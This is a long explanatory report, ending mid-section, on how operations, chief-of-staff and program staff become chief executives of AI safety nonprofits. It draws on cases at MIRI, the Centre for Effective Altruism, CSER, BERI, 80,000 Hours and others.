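# How operations, chief-of-staff and program staff become chief executives of AI safety nonprofits

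## The jobs involved and how small safety nonprofits are run

A safety nonprofit is one whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. Some do technical research, while others test AI models for dangerous abilities, advise governments, or train people who want to enter the field. Adjacent nonprofits supply them with people, money or services. Examples are 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and community programs; and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups.

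Nearly all AI safety nonprofits are small. Forty staff is a lot, and few have reached a hundred. Many began as a handful of researchers with a grant, and often a researcher is in charge. But some have, or have had, a chief executive who spent their earlier years in the field managing budgets, hiring, running fellowships or handling another leader's email.

### The board and the chief executive

The chief executive runs the organization and answers to its board of directors, usually a few people with jobs elsewhere. BoardSource's *Board Member Roles and Responsibilities*, a guide for American nonprofits, lists choosing, supporting and evaluating the chief executive among the board's basic duties. Removing the chief executive is legally simple. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5213*, for instance, officers serve "at the pleasure of the board" unless the bylaws provide otherwise,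 though a dismissed chief executive may still have rights under an employment contract.

The board generally hires the chief executive, who generally hires the other paid officers, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Nonprofit Directors and Officers*. In practice, a chief executive can usually hire, dismiss, reorganize and spend alone, within a budget the board has approved. Chief executives should not decide their own pay alone. The IRS, the US tax authority, asks nonprofits on their annual return whether the board or a committee without conflicts of interest approved the chief executive's pay.

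### The jobs below the top

Operations is the work that keeps an organization going: finance, hiring, legal compliance, offices, events and internal systems. A head of operations manages that work, and a chief operating officer (COO) does so as part of a wider job. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, described the difference in spring 2026, when it advertised for a "Director of Operations / Chief Operating Officer" without having decided which it wanted. Under either title, the new hire would lead the operations team, write the budgets and forecast how long the money would last. Only a COO would also coordinate the executive team, perhaps manage other directors, and run the organization day to day without supervision, so that LawAI's Director could concentrate on strategy.

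A head of operations can typically decide alone which payroll provider to use or how staff claim expenses. A COO can also decide whether the research or events team gets the next hire when both want it. Neither would normally drop a research program without involving the chief executive.

A chief of staff helps one leader get more done, using authority delegated by that leader. The Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* (2026), a job advertisement from a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, lists duties that include running the weekly executive meeting and making decisions on the President's behalf "when necessary". The person is also supposed to build systems that let the organization run for two weeks or more without the President. GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff* describes a similar post at an AI policy think tank, where the holder takes on decisions that would otherwise go to the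 executive director and judges which ones still need him. What a chief of staff may decide alone therefore depends on how well that person can predict the leader's answer, and the leader can quickly expand or reduce the job.

The COO and chief of staff roles overlap a good deal. LawAI was recruiting a chief of staff that same spring, and wanted both to be a "thought partner" for the Director. The COO would be responsible for finances and the operations team, while the chief of staff would set organizational goals with the Director, look after staff morale and watch for risks.

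Program staff design and run fellowships, courses, events, publications or outreach. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, an 80,000 Hours career review based partly on interviews with people in the field, program managers propose a strategy and criteria for success, then carry out the project. "Propose" suggests that someone else approves the program and its budget, but program managers still decide a lot, and some of their decisions affect more than logistics. GovAI's fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year, so whoever designs the selection process influences who gets to work on AI policy.

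### Five, thirty and a hundred people

All of these jobs change with headcount. FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit in Berkeley that started in July 2022, is a good running example because it has advertised for operations staff at several stages of its growth.

FAR.AI had six full-time staff when it advertised for its first operations hire (*Operations Manager*, 2022). Until then, the executives and other staff had split the work. The new person would screen résumés, book travel, track expenses, triage the executives' email and calendars, and eventually help with grant applications and new programs. At this size, one person runs operations and also does part of a chief of staff's job and a little of a program manager's. The chief executive may well still be doing research, and decides nearly everything else in conversation. Another organization can even provide the legal entity. FAR.AI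 then had a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its tax-exempt status and handles its money.

Some small organizations have a COO, but the role is closer to co-leader. SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer (COO)* describes a job that covers fundraising, management, hiring and strategy, and the executive director may share any of these duties.

According to *Business Operations Manager* (2024), FAR.AI was an independent charity with 14 staff and already had a COO, who was looking for someone to take over budgets, bookkeeping and contact with lawyers. By August 2025 it had about 30 people and an annual budget above $10 million. The next COO, according to *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, would manage the leads of the finance, people and business operations departments and prepare the organization for 75 or more staff. At 30 people, the chief executive can no longer follow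 every project and starts to work through department heads. A chief of staff also begins to make sense, because more decisions need the chief executive's limited time. Program managers now run a fellowship or a conference series as their main job, with a budget and perhaps an assistant.

The hundred-person case is partly extrapolation. FAR.AI had passed 40 staff when it advertised for a *Head of People*, who would report to the COO and take over hiring, pay scales and employment law in several countries while the organization grew to 75 or more within a year. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* mentions an unnamed nonprofit that planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80. At a hundred staff, the chief executive would spend most of the week on the board, funders, public representation and choosing senior staff. The COO would run several departments, and the head of operations would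 be one of many department heads. Program managers would report to a program director and might never need to discuss their budgets with the chief executive. There might be several chiefs of staff, some of them well below the top. The Center for AI Safety was not near a hundred staff, but its *CAIS Job Opening* was for a chief of staff to the Head of Public Engagement.

### Routine operations and judgment about the mission

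"Operations" covers two very different kinds of work. Routine operations is work that a competent outsider can do without knowing what the organization is for, such as running payroll, filing taxes, keeping the books and registering with the state. 80,000 Hours found that COOs in the field almost always hand payroll and taxes to junior staff or outside consultants, even in small teams where they still run hiring rounds themselves.

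The IRS makes a similar distinction in its disclosure rules. A nonprofit must disclose that it uses an outside company for management duties, such as hiring, supervising staff or planning budgets. It doesn't have to disclose an outside payroll processor, because payroll processing doesn't involve significant managerial decisions.

The other kind of operations work needs judgment about the mission. 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, an older review based on a 2017 survey and input from 12 people who had done such work, includes decisions about how much legal risk to run when applying for staff visas, whether a professional accountant is worth the extra money, and how to design a fair hiring process. The newer review adds budgeting under a forecast of AI progress. To write that budget well, staff need to understand what the organization's leaders believe about AI progress, because leaders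 who think the next three years will be decisive have a reason to spend reserves that an ordinary charity would keep.

Hiring managers call this understanding "context". It can also be called field knowledge, meaning familiarity with the arguments about AI risk, the organizations involved and their strategies. Organizations disagree about how much of it an operations leader needs. 80,000 Hours considers some of it critical for senior posts, but less important for narrow ones such as building IT systems. Its evidence is mostly what employers told it, and it also recruits people into these careers. By contrast, FAR.AI's 2025 search for a chief operating officer (COO) did not require experience in AI or research, and exposure to AI safety was only nice to have.

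A single task often involves both routine work and judgment. Paying staff, for example, includes sending out salaries, which is routine, and deciding whether engineers should earn twice what event staff earn, which takes judgment. A job title is therefore a poor guide to what somebody has practiced. Two people may each have been an "operations manager" for five years, one reconciling accounts and the other making decisions the chief executive would otherwise have made.

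### Why titles mislead

Titles for the top job are no more reliable. Alicia Schatteman, who directs a university center for nonprofit studies, writes that there is no firm rule for naming a nonprofit's senior staff member. In her experience, "executive director" is more common, and "CEO" tends to come from board members who know the title from business. "Executive director" was the usual title in the mid-20th century, and "president and CEO" gained ground in the century's last decades, according to Arizona State University's Lodestar Center, a nonprofit research center. Under a definition that Thomson Reuters publishes, the board picks the title and can choose "managing director", but in other organizations the managing director is the second in command.

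Malo Bourgon, then COO of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety nonprofits, took over its top job in 2023. He became "CEO", although his predecessor, Nate Soares, had been "Executive Director". MIRI explained that it puts "director" in a title only if the person sits on its board of directors, which Soares did and Bourgon did not. The new title is therefore not evidence that the job's powers changed.

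"President" is probably the most confusing title. As MIRI's President, Soares had a central role in vision and strategy but was no longer the senior executive. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* also lists a President and a separate CEO. But under the default rule in the California Corporations Code, the president is the chief executive, and if there is no president, the chair of the board is. A California nonprofit that wants a president and a different chief executive has to specify this in its articles or bylaws.

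Lower titles also cover different work at different organizations. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects biological risk, advertised for its first chief of staff to "build the operational backbone" of the organization, work that a head of operations would do elsewhere.

For its annual return, the IRS defines a "top management official" by responsibility rather than title, as the person ultimately responsible for carrying out the board's decisions or for supervising the organization's management. "Chief executive" can serve as a plain name for this role, which two people can share.

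### Operations-origin leaders and researcher-leaders

Careers can be classified the same way. An operations-origin leader is a chief executive who, before the appointment, spent more of their working time in the field on operations, chief-of-staff or program work than on anything else. A researcher-leader is one who spent the most time on research. Degrees don't count as work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had a PhD when he became executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, but according to 80,000 Hours he had started in the field as an academic project manager. That post counts as operations, and his doctorate doesn't count as research. A chief executive with no earlier work in the field, such as one hired straight from a bank or a ministry, belongs in neither group.

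The rule works well for people who have done one kind of work, but badly for a mixed career like this invented but plausible one. Dana finishes a four-year PhD on the robustness of neural networks and joins a safety nonprofit, where she does research for two years and then runs the fellowship program for three. She spends the next eighteen months as a research manager, planning projects, reviewing drafts and keeping other people's research on schedule. She then spends a year as COO before the board makes her chief executive.

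Dana's fellowship and COO work add up to four years. Her research adds up to two years, or three and a half if research management counts. Either way she is an operations-origin leader, though by only six months in the second case. But her four-year PhD was on a safety topic, and someone could fairly object that it was work in the field, even though the rule doesn't count degrees. Including both the PhD and research management would bring her research total to seven and a half years and make her a research-origin leader.

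People like Dana are best listed separately as mixed cases. The field has so few chief executives that moving two or three of them from one group to the other could create or erase a difference between the groups.

Several questions about these leaders remain. How do people rise from operations, chief-of-staff and program posts to the top job, and why do boards pick them? Which of their skills transfer, and which do they have to learn late? When a research-trained founder hands some or all of the management to someone else, what does the founder keep? Once a person with an operations background is in charge, does the organization change its priorities or pursue the same ones with better administration?

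## Rising from operations to chief executive inside one organization

In the best-documented cases, operations hires who became chief executive were doing the work long before they were appointed. They took tasks off the leader, learned what every team did, became second in command, and eventually ran the organization day to day while someone else was still chief executive. This progression can stop well before an appointment as chief executive.

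### How the climb works and where it stalls

The rise to chief executive starts with small tasks. Suppose the executive director of a ten-person nonprofit spends a day a week on visas, budgets and hiring, and a new operations manager takes over the visas. If the visas come through and the director never has to ask about them, the operations manager will probably get the budget next. Carrick Flynn, who started as an office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research center, told 80,000 Hours that a task he has to check on stays an "open loop" and splits his attention. He would rather have ten slow, steady workers than a very fast one who drops things.

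Some people never get past this point. Their leader may be unable to delegate anything important, or their work may be all bookkeeping and payroll, from which a board learns very little about their judgment. 80,000 Hours also thinks that people who don't care much about the mission are hard to promote, because a leader has to embody it to motivate everyone else, though some of the people it interviewed put less weight on this.

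Operations staff also learn what is happening on every team. Whoever pays the invoices and runs the hiring rounds finds out which project is over budget and which researcher is thinking of leaving. They see less of the organization as it grows. FAR.AI's first operations hire in 2022 could expect to work on nearly everything, while someone joining its finance department three years later would mostly have seen finance. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to learn operations at a startup to pick one with 10 to 100 employees, because larger companies tend to offer narrow roles and smaller ones often have no time to train anybody.

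Becoming second in command depends partly on luck, because the post has to exist and be vacant. A two-person organization doesn't need a COO, and one with forty staff may already have a COO who is unlikely to leave soon, or may recruit the next one from outside, as FAR.AI set out to do in 2025.

After that, a chief executive who prefers research or public speaking will let daily decisions drift to the COO, and staff soon learn to go to the COO for them. But this arrangement can last for years without a change in titles, because the leader keeps a position that helps with funders and journalists, the COO has interesting work, and the board sees nothing to fix. A COO may also run everything internal but have little say in strategy, in which case calling them the real chief executive is an exaggeration.

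A COO can become chief executive only if the current one leaves and the board prefers the COO to anyone it could find in an outside search. Taking on more work doesn't produce that last promotion.

### Malo Bourgon at MIRI

Bourgon moved slowly through all of these stages at MIRI. He studied engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario, where his master's project was on detecting inefficient electric motors. He joined MIRI as a program management analyst soon after finishing the degree in early 2012.

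Much of Bourgon's work at MIRI went beyond the routine operations his title suggests. When MIRI promoted him in 2016, Nate Soares, the executive director, credited him with coordinating its first research workshops and setting up its recruitment pipeline. Bourgon had also worked out the immigration procedure that let MIRI hire researchers from abroad. He had put together nearly every system and piece of software MIRI used, either alone or with Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph. In 2014 he led MIRI's campaign in a 24-hour fundraising drive, which brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes, at least $61,330 of it from outside the usual donors.

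The 2016 promotion made Bourgon COO and, in Soares's words, "second-in-command". He would supervise the operations team, plan events, manage the money and help with strategy. Soares expected this to give him more time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research. Bourgon had also recently begun representing MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organizations, government agencies and AI companies. That probably helped him later, since a board takes a bigger risk by promoting a COO whom no funder has met.

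Bourgon told 80,000 Hours that people got ahead at MIRI by always trying to "eat" their superior's job. He tried to take on as much of Soares's work as he could, while the office manager was trying to take on all of Bourgon's. He encouraged people with operations skills to take entry-level jobs and build up from there.

The advice depends on having a boss who is glad to hand over parts of the job. Soares was, because he wanted the time for other things. A chief executive who enjoys budgets and staff meetings, or who worries about rivals, might take the same behavior badly. Bourgon could also move up more easily because people below him, including the office manager, were already learning to do his job.

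MIRI gave three men titles for work they were already partly doing. Bourgon began a trial as chief executive in February 2023, and MIRI made the appointment official in June, while it was also changing its strategy. Vermeer, who had already been overseeing the operations team for some time, succeeded Bourgon as COO. Jimmy Rintjema, who had worked for MIRI since 2015 and had gradually taken over HR and finance, became chief financial officer.

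Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". He wrote that Bourgon had run MIRI day to day for many years and had done it well. One example he gave was a rural residence that Bourgon acquired and got running smoothly for staff who wanted to avoid cities during the COVID pandemic.

This somewhat understates the change. The same announcement said Bourgon was taking on "a lot more decision-making authority" and more responsibility for steering the organization. Bourgon described something in between in an online reply to a reader. He wrote that as COO he had increasingly done what a chief executive does at most organizations, but that Soares was "definitely still the one in charge" and had a large effect on MIRI's culture.

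The reader had asked why MIRI would enshrine the status quo when Soares had admitted that morale was low. Bourgon answered that most people at MIRI were pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, and that the situation had felt increasingly dire. Soares, the chief executive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had lost hope in the research directions they had believed in most, and had found no others that gave them much hope. Bourgon thought it had been rough on the organization that both leaders showed their despair openly. He considered himself stronger than Soares at some parts of management and leading people, and hoped to "rally the troops" in a way Soares had not.

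Soares thought Bourgon was the better choice for a different reason. Public attention to AI had opened up social and political possibilities, and Soares expected Bourgon to make better use of them than he himself would have.

Both men were writing when the appointment was new, so their accounts are good evidence of why MIRI made it but not of whether morale improved. 80,000 Hours still described Bourgon as MIRI's CEO in August 2026. It had taken him eleven years to get the job, about seven of them as COO.

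### Two quick promotions at the Centre for Effective Altruism

Tara Mac Aulay rose much faster at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. She joined in 2015 to manage operations and soon became COO. In 2016 CEA merged four loosely connected teams into one organization, which needed a single leader.

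The job went to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and CEA trustee, rather than to Mac Aulay. MacAskill explained in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* that he had time because publicity for his book had died down and his new university contract involved much less teaching. Mac Aulay remained COO and also took charge of the division responsible for conferences, local groups and CEA's online presence. This was arguably better preparation than the title would have been, because it put an operations manager in charge of the organization's main programs.

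By October 2017 MacAskill had opportunities in academia and the media that he did not want to pass up, so he became President and Mac Aulay became CEO. He wrote in the announcement (CEA 2017) that the new titles largely matched "existing de facto roles", since Mac Aulay had been setting strategy and managing the team for many months. Soares described MIRI's change in much the same way six years later. In both organizations the COO had to wait until the leader wanted to do something else, which at CEA depended on MacAskill's teaching load and book publicity.

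Mac Aulay held the title for about seven months. In May 2018, CEA (2018) announced that she was leaving for a new, unnamed project that it called urgent and highly speculative. She had been cutting her hours for months. By CEA's account, its trustees, key staff and advisers agreed that she should go, so she doesn't seem to have left because of poor performance. Mac Aulay had co-founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Sam Bankman-Fried in 2017. According to DL News, she raised concerns about him in 2018 and left the firm several months later.

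Her successor at CEA, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, rose even faster. She went from marketing and communications manager to head of community in August 2017, then became COO in February 2018 and CEO that May. CEA again said that the title had come after the work, and that she had already been acting as chief executive for several months.

In February 2019 Hesketh-Rowe agreed to step down. CEA (2019) reported "nothing but praise" for her time as COO, called the CEO's job incredibly challenging, and did not explain what had gone wrong. Departure announcements tend to be kind, so the praise may not mean much, but if it is accurate, she was a good COO who did not work out as chief executive.

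One possible reason is that CEA had little chance to find out beforehand. Hesketh-Rowe had held the COO title for about three months, and her time as acting chief executive overlapped with Mac Aulay's gradual withdrawal. MIRI gave Bourgon a trial even after watching him as COO for seven years. Two organizations are too few to show whether the slower route is safer, but a board that promotes someone every few months has less evidence for each decision. After Hesketh-Rowe left, CEA ran a search for its next CEO.

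### From Oxford to Cambridge

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh only partly fits the pattern, because he became a chief executive by changing organizations. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he says he started at Oxford as an academic project manager in September 2011 and was in effect a deputy director of FHI from then until 2015. During that time, FHI's full-time staff grew from 5 to 16 and its annual budget more than doubled. He appointed a director of research and a director of operations, who took over his responsibilities when he left.

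Meanwhile he was helping to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival. He became its first executive director in October 2014, six months before he left Oxford. His background was useful to a new research center because he knew the field and the founders, and since January 2013 he had led fundraising efforts worth more than £6 million in total.

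He was also less purely an operations person than Bourgon. In 2014 he published work on bacterial genomes and co-wrote a paper on the record of past AI predictions. A university may find it easier to put a published researcher in charge of academics than an equally good administrator without publications.

His later career shows that titles and authority don't always match in a university. According to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he led CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020 and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. In May 2023, CSER announced that Matthew Connelly, a history professor at Columbia University, would become the permanent director (CSER, 2023). Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed at CSER to concentrate more on AI governance and safety research, according to *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly*. He now directs a research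 program on AI.

He may not have wanted the permanent job, but his case shows another way an insider's rise can stop. An insider can run a university center for two years as acting director and still see the post go to a professor from elsewhere. A donor made this outside appointment possible. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a grant that paid for a five-year director's position. Connelly stayed for eighteen months, until January 2025, according to CSER's *Matthew Connelly*.

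80,000 Hours warns that moving from operations into research doesn't normally work. Ó hÉigeartaigh made that move, but he already had a doctorate and a publication record.

### A deputy hired to take over

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) advertised for a deputy director who would "eventually run BERI". Elizabeth Cooper, its executive director, posted the advertisement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and called the job "an explicit succession position". The deputy would handle accounting, compliance in several countries, grants, contracts and HR, work that Cooper compared to five or six jobs at a larger organization. The pay was $110,000 to $150,000 a year.

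Cooper had been deputy director herself by 2024 at the latest, when she was a visiting researcher in Cambridge, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*. She had few levels to rise through, since BERI's full-time core staff had grown from one person to two in 2023, according to *BERI's 2024 goals and predictions*. A deputy in a team of two learns the whole organization quickly and has no internal rivals, but gets little practice at managing people.

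Her predecessor, Sawyer Bernath, is harder to classify because sources differ on when he began leading BERI. He had managed production at two manufacturing companies before joining. *Sawyer Bernath*, a biography on FAR.AI's website, lists him as BERI's leader from 2019 to 2024, whereas EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists him as leader only from 2020. He was an operations-origin leader if he spent the first year in a lower post, but if he started at the top, he had no earlier work in the field and belongs in neither group. He later returned to operations as operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

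Naming the post a succession position removes some of the uncertainty that Bourgon and Mac Aulay faced, because the candidate knows from the start that the leader means to leave. But the candidate doesn't know when "eventually" will be, and a board can change its mind. BERI is also a special case because its main work is administrative support, which it provides to more than 115 research collaborations in 15 countries. The person who knows most about contracts and compliance there is therefore an expert in the organization's main work. At a research institute, the same person would be an expert in something the researchers need but mostly don't think about.

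### Why some operations staff rise quickly

80,000 Hours says people in junior operations jobs have sometimes risen fast because their organizations were growing, management and operations skills were in short supply, and the work put them at the center of the organization, where they gained knowledge and built relationships.

Growth explains some of the cases well. CEA had been doubling in size about every 18 months, and by October 2017 it needed another layer of managers under Mac Aulay. Hesketh-Rowe ran one of the five new teams. FHI tripled its staff while Ó hÉigeartaigh was there. But growth mostly creates jobs in middle management, and an organization that doubles in size still has one chief executive. The top job opened at MIRI because Soares stepped aside, and at CEA because MacAskill and later Mac Aulay did. CSER was new, so nobody had to leave. MIRI made its change after several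 years in which Soares had seen few hopeful paths, rather than during a boom. For the final promotion to chief executive, the incumbent's willingness to step down, which 80,000 Hours leaves out, seems to matter more than growth.

Surveys show a shortage of management and operations skills, though they measure it crudely. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 survey of leaders of effective altruism organizations, generalist research scored 20 as a need at the respondents' own organizations, management 15, operations 10 and technical AI expertise 9. The career review that reproduces these scores doesn't state how many leaders answered. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from 2025, draws on 38 people who run AI safety organizations. They named great chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find, along with people who have policy experience or speak Mandarin, but 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many gave each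 answer.

In its August 2026 review, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which organizations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts. One was its own and may be the same survey of 38 leaders, and the other came from a grantmaker. The review gives no sample size for either.

A shortage of good COOs can also hold them back. If they are nearly impossible to replace, a chief executive has every reason to keep them in that role. Bourgon's habit of letting others take over his work helped here, since Vermeer was ready to step in as COO. An operations manager who keeps all the passwords and never trains a deputy may become too hard to replace to be promoted.

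The shortage favors insiders mainly because outsiders rarely have both management experience and field knowledge. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy. The August 2026 review reports that many AI safety organizations have therefore prioritized training early-career staff and promoting them into senior positions over hiring externally. This is the strongest evidence that the route is open to more than a few lucky people, but 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many organizations do this, and "senior positions" includes many jobs below chief executive.

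Being at the center of the organization clearly helped Bourgon, who had built most of MIRI's systems and helped with its recruitment. It seems to have helped Flynn too. He arrived at FHI on a three-week contract as an office manager and became an assistant director at the Centre for the Governance of AI, managing research, though he cautioned that he had a strong CV and was probably not typical. Other positions can be central too. Hesketh-Rowe came up through marketing and community work and went from manager to CEO in nine months. Ó hÉigeartaigh became a chief executive at a different university, so knowing how FHI's teams worked can't have been his main appeal, but he could bring his contacts, fundraising record and knowledge of the field.

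Another weakness of all three explanations is that 80,000 Hours started from people who had succeeded. Its older review lists four examples of rapid promotion: Mac Aulay, Bourgon, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kyle Scott, who went from personal assistant at FHI to manager at BERI. All four were among the 12 people whose input shaped the review. They know how their own promotions happened, but they are poorly placed to report on colleagues who did similar work for years and then left the field.

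We don't know how many people took operations jobs at these organizations in the same years, so we can't tell from these three cases how likely such a rise is. Three future chief executives out of 10 people would be a remarkable result, but three out of 100 would be 3%, and a newcomer would be unwise to plan on it. Growth, scarce skills and a central position may also have been just as common among the people who never rose, in which case they don't explain much about who did.

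## Rising from chief-of-staff and program posts

An operations manager who becomes chief executive has usually taken over one area of internal work after another. A chief of staff may never run a department. Most of the job is making decisions as the leader would, which is good practice for the leader's job, but the leader may be the only person who sees most of that work. Program staff, by contrast, run something that outsiders can join, attend or read, so funders and other organizations can form an opinion of them without asking their boss.

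### Learning to decide as the leader would

Suppose a chief executive gets 40 requests a week for money, meetings or approval. A new chief of staff drafts a reply to each one, and in the first month the chief executive rewrites half of them. After a year and about 2,000 drafts, the chief executive changes one or two a week and no longer reads most of the others. The chief executive corrects an operations manager in the same way, but mostly on operations, while the chief of staff is corrected on research plans, donors, new hires and quarrels between managers.

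80,000 Hours describes two kinds of chief of staff. Some work across everything the leader does, sitting in on most meetings and managing the inbox. Others take over part of the leader's work, such as communications or managing some of the staff. Both are supposed to end up leading projects with little supervision.

Employers use closeness to the chief executive to recruit. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *A unique opportunity to be in the room where it happens* is an advertisement for an associate to work with the chief executive and the chief of staff, at an organization with around 50 staff and a budget above $30 million. Someone in that job can watch a budget dispute or a difficult dismissal years before they would have to handle one.

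A chief of staff watches the chief executive make decisions but isn't responsible for them. If a chief of staff recommends closing a program and the closure goes badly, the board will blame the chief executive, who made the decision. Agreeing with the leader is also a poor test of judgment when the leader is wrong. A chief of staff who has learned to predict the decisions of a boss who hires too quickly will probably hire too quickly as well.

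Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a chief of staff is any good. 80,000 Hours points out that managers and operators, unlike researchers, can't easily show work that demonstrates their judgment. This is worse for chiefs of staff, because some of their best work goes out under someone else's name. One told 80,000 Hours about drafting public communications for the chief executive. Readers would have credited the chief executive for any that were good. So a chief of staff who wants a bigger job needs a sponsor, and usually only the boss knows their work well enough to be one.

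Many chiefs of staff now work under a department head and learn how a department head thinks. In late November 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* listed a chief of staff and a deputy in the chief executive's office, and other chiefs of staff for operations, for marketing and communications, and for community growth. Joris Pijpers, the chief of staff for community growth, had previously led the team that supports university groups, so people also move from program work into chief-of-staff posts.

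### Howie Lempel at 80,000 Hours

Howie Lempel left Yale Law School after two years to join Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that the charity evaluator GiveWell was then incubating. He was Open Philanthropy's first program officer for global catastrophic risks. He later became chief of staff at 80,000 Hours under Benjamin Todd, its founder and chief executive.

In May 2022, 80,000 Hours announced that Lempel would become chief executive and Todd would become President. Todd wrote that after ten years he had become less excited about several parts of running the organization. He had asked the board to investigate, and it recommended Lempel as the best person to take 80,000 Hours "to its next level of scale".

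Todd knew Lempel's work better than anyone, but he also wanted to give up the job, which gave him a motive to believe his chief of staff was ready for it. The board's role matters because it could check his opinion, though the announcement doesn't mention any other candidates or explain how the board reached its view.

Todd expected the transition to go smoothly, partly because Lempel was already doing several parts of the job. Lempel was to take the title that week and take over the rest of the work within about a month. Malo Bourgon's trial at MIRI, by comparison, took about four months. Todd would continue to advise on strategy and the website, and would also write and help with outreach, but without set responsibilities. He also had a growing list of projects he wanted to explore.

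Lempel said he did not expect major changes in strategic direction and was excited about the existing plans to expand the four programs. A board that promotes a chief of staff can generally expect such continuity, which is an advantage if the strategy is working. If the board wants a new strategy, it has a reason to look elsewhere.

Lempel wasn't in the post long enough to show how he would have done over several years. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a lot of work in effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. About six months after his promotion, Lempel took leave to become interim chief executive of Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK (EV UK). 80,000 Hours and CEA were then legally projects of EV UK and its linked American charity (EV US).

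Lempel's stand-in at 80,000 Hours came from operations. Effective Ventures reported that Brenton Mayer, who had been director of internal systems, became interim chief executive in December. Lempel did not return to the role, and in autumn 2023 he announced he was taking a new job at Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours later chose Niel Bowerman as its next chief executive (80,000 Hours, 2024).

Lempel doesn't fit neatly into the classification of leaders either. His chief-of-staff work counts toward an operations background, but his grantmaking was neither research nor operations. A good grantmaker has to understand the arguments for many projects without carrying any of them out, which is arguably closer to a chief executive's job than research or operations is.

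### Zachary Robinson's three organizations

Zachary Robinson became a chief executive by leaving Open Philanthropy, where he was chief of staff. Before joining it, he had been a consultant at Bain and Company and then director of product and strategy at a startup. As chief of staff he managed communications and grantmaking teams, developed policies for the whole organization, and identified new causes for its global health and wellbeing program to support. This was a large job for a chief of staff, since those who mainly handle the leader's inbox and meetings don't manage teams.

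In January 2023, EV US made Robinson its interim chief executive, two months after Lempel had taken the equivalent job at its British counterpart. Neither charity had previously had a chief executive, and the people who ran CEA, 80,000 Hours and the other projects had reported directly to the boards. But the projects were not separate legal entities, so the charities had to deal with the legal and financial trouble after FTX's collapse. Board members had been doing executive work and wanted to hand it over.

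The interim chief executives were to deal with the crisis and help move the charities to a better long-term structure. They also coordinated the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies, but left each project's leadership in place. Robinson therefore had little to do with designing conferences or choosing which groups to support. But the board now saw his work directly and could judge it without asking his old boss.

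This board and its British counterpart later vouched for him, writing in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO* (2023) that they could "personally attest" to his leadership and judgment from working with him at EV US. They chose him after a search that considered hundreds of people, and he started in February 2024. His former colleagues at Open Philanthropy also mattered to CEA, because Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

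According to *Zachary Robinson*, an older biography from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Robinson was for a time chief executive of CEA while still holding the same post at EV US, its fiscal sponsor.

By late November 2026, Robinson had been chief executive of CEA for nearly three years, about twice the combined tenure of Tara Mac Aulay and Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, the two insiders CEA promoted quickly. The organizations and circumstances were different enough that this is weak evidence of whether chiefs of staff last longer than COOs.

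His results so far are mixed but mostly good, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) own account. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), which Robinson wrote with his chief of staff, reports that engagement with CEA's programs grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. Engagement had declined moderately over 2023 and 2024, which included his first year. Staff rose from 42 to 66, and the operations team from 5 to 16. Communications went worse, even though he had managed communications at Open Philanthropy. CEA had one full-time communications employee at the start of 2025 and wanted seven by the end of the year, but reached only three. Separating from Effective Ventures also took longer than planned.

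The growth is hard to credit to Robinson alone, because the movement was recovering from a scandal and might have grown under someone else. But his earlier jobs had prepared him for work like hiring, budgeting and setting up an operations department.

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports work on getting AI systems to cooperate with each other and with people, named Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive. According to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), she had spent two years as strategy principal at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, working with its executive team while it grew from dozens to hundreds of staff. She helped develop the institute's priorities and made sure its structure supported them. This is close to a chief of staff's work, though she did not have the title. The foundation already had a research director,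 Lewis Hammond, so it could look for someone to build the organization around the research. Goebelbecker was due to start in October 2026, and it is too early to say how she is doing.

### Program staff and work that outsiders can see

A program manager's work is easier to inspect. Thousands of people may apply to a fellowship, and some of the graduates go on to work for other organizations in the field. Speakers will remember a badly run conference. 80,000 Hours says program managers also plan how to track a project's effects over time, so a good one can present figures in an interview. They may also face little competition. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested.

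Policy campaigns are especially visible. Sunny Gandhi rose from vice president of political affairs to co-executive director of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode in 2020 while in high school, is now its president. Encode listed Gandhi under his new title in early 2026, though the biography below it still used the old one. According to Encode's *Sunny Gandhi*, he worked on several state AI safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and helped defeat federal provisions that would have overridden state AI laws.

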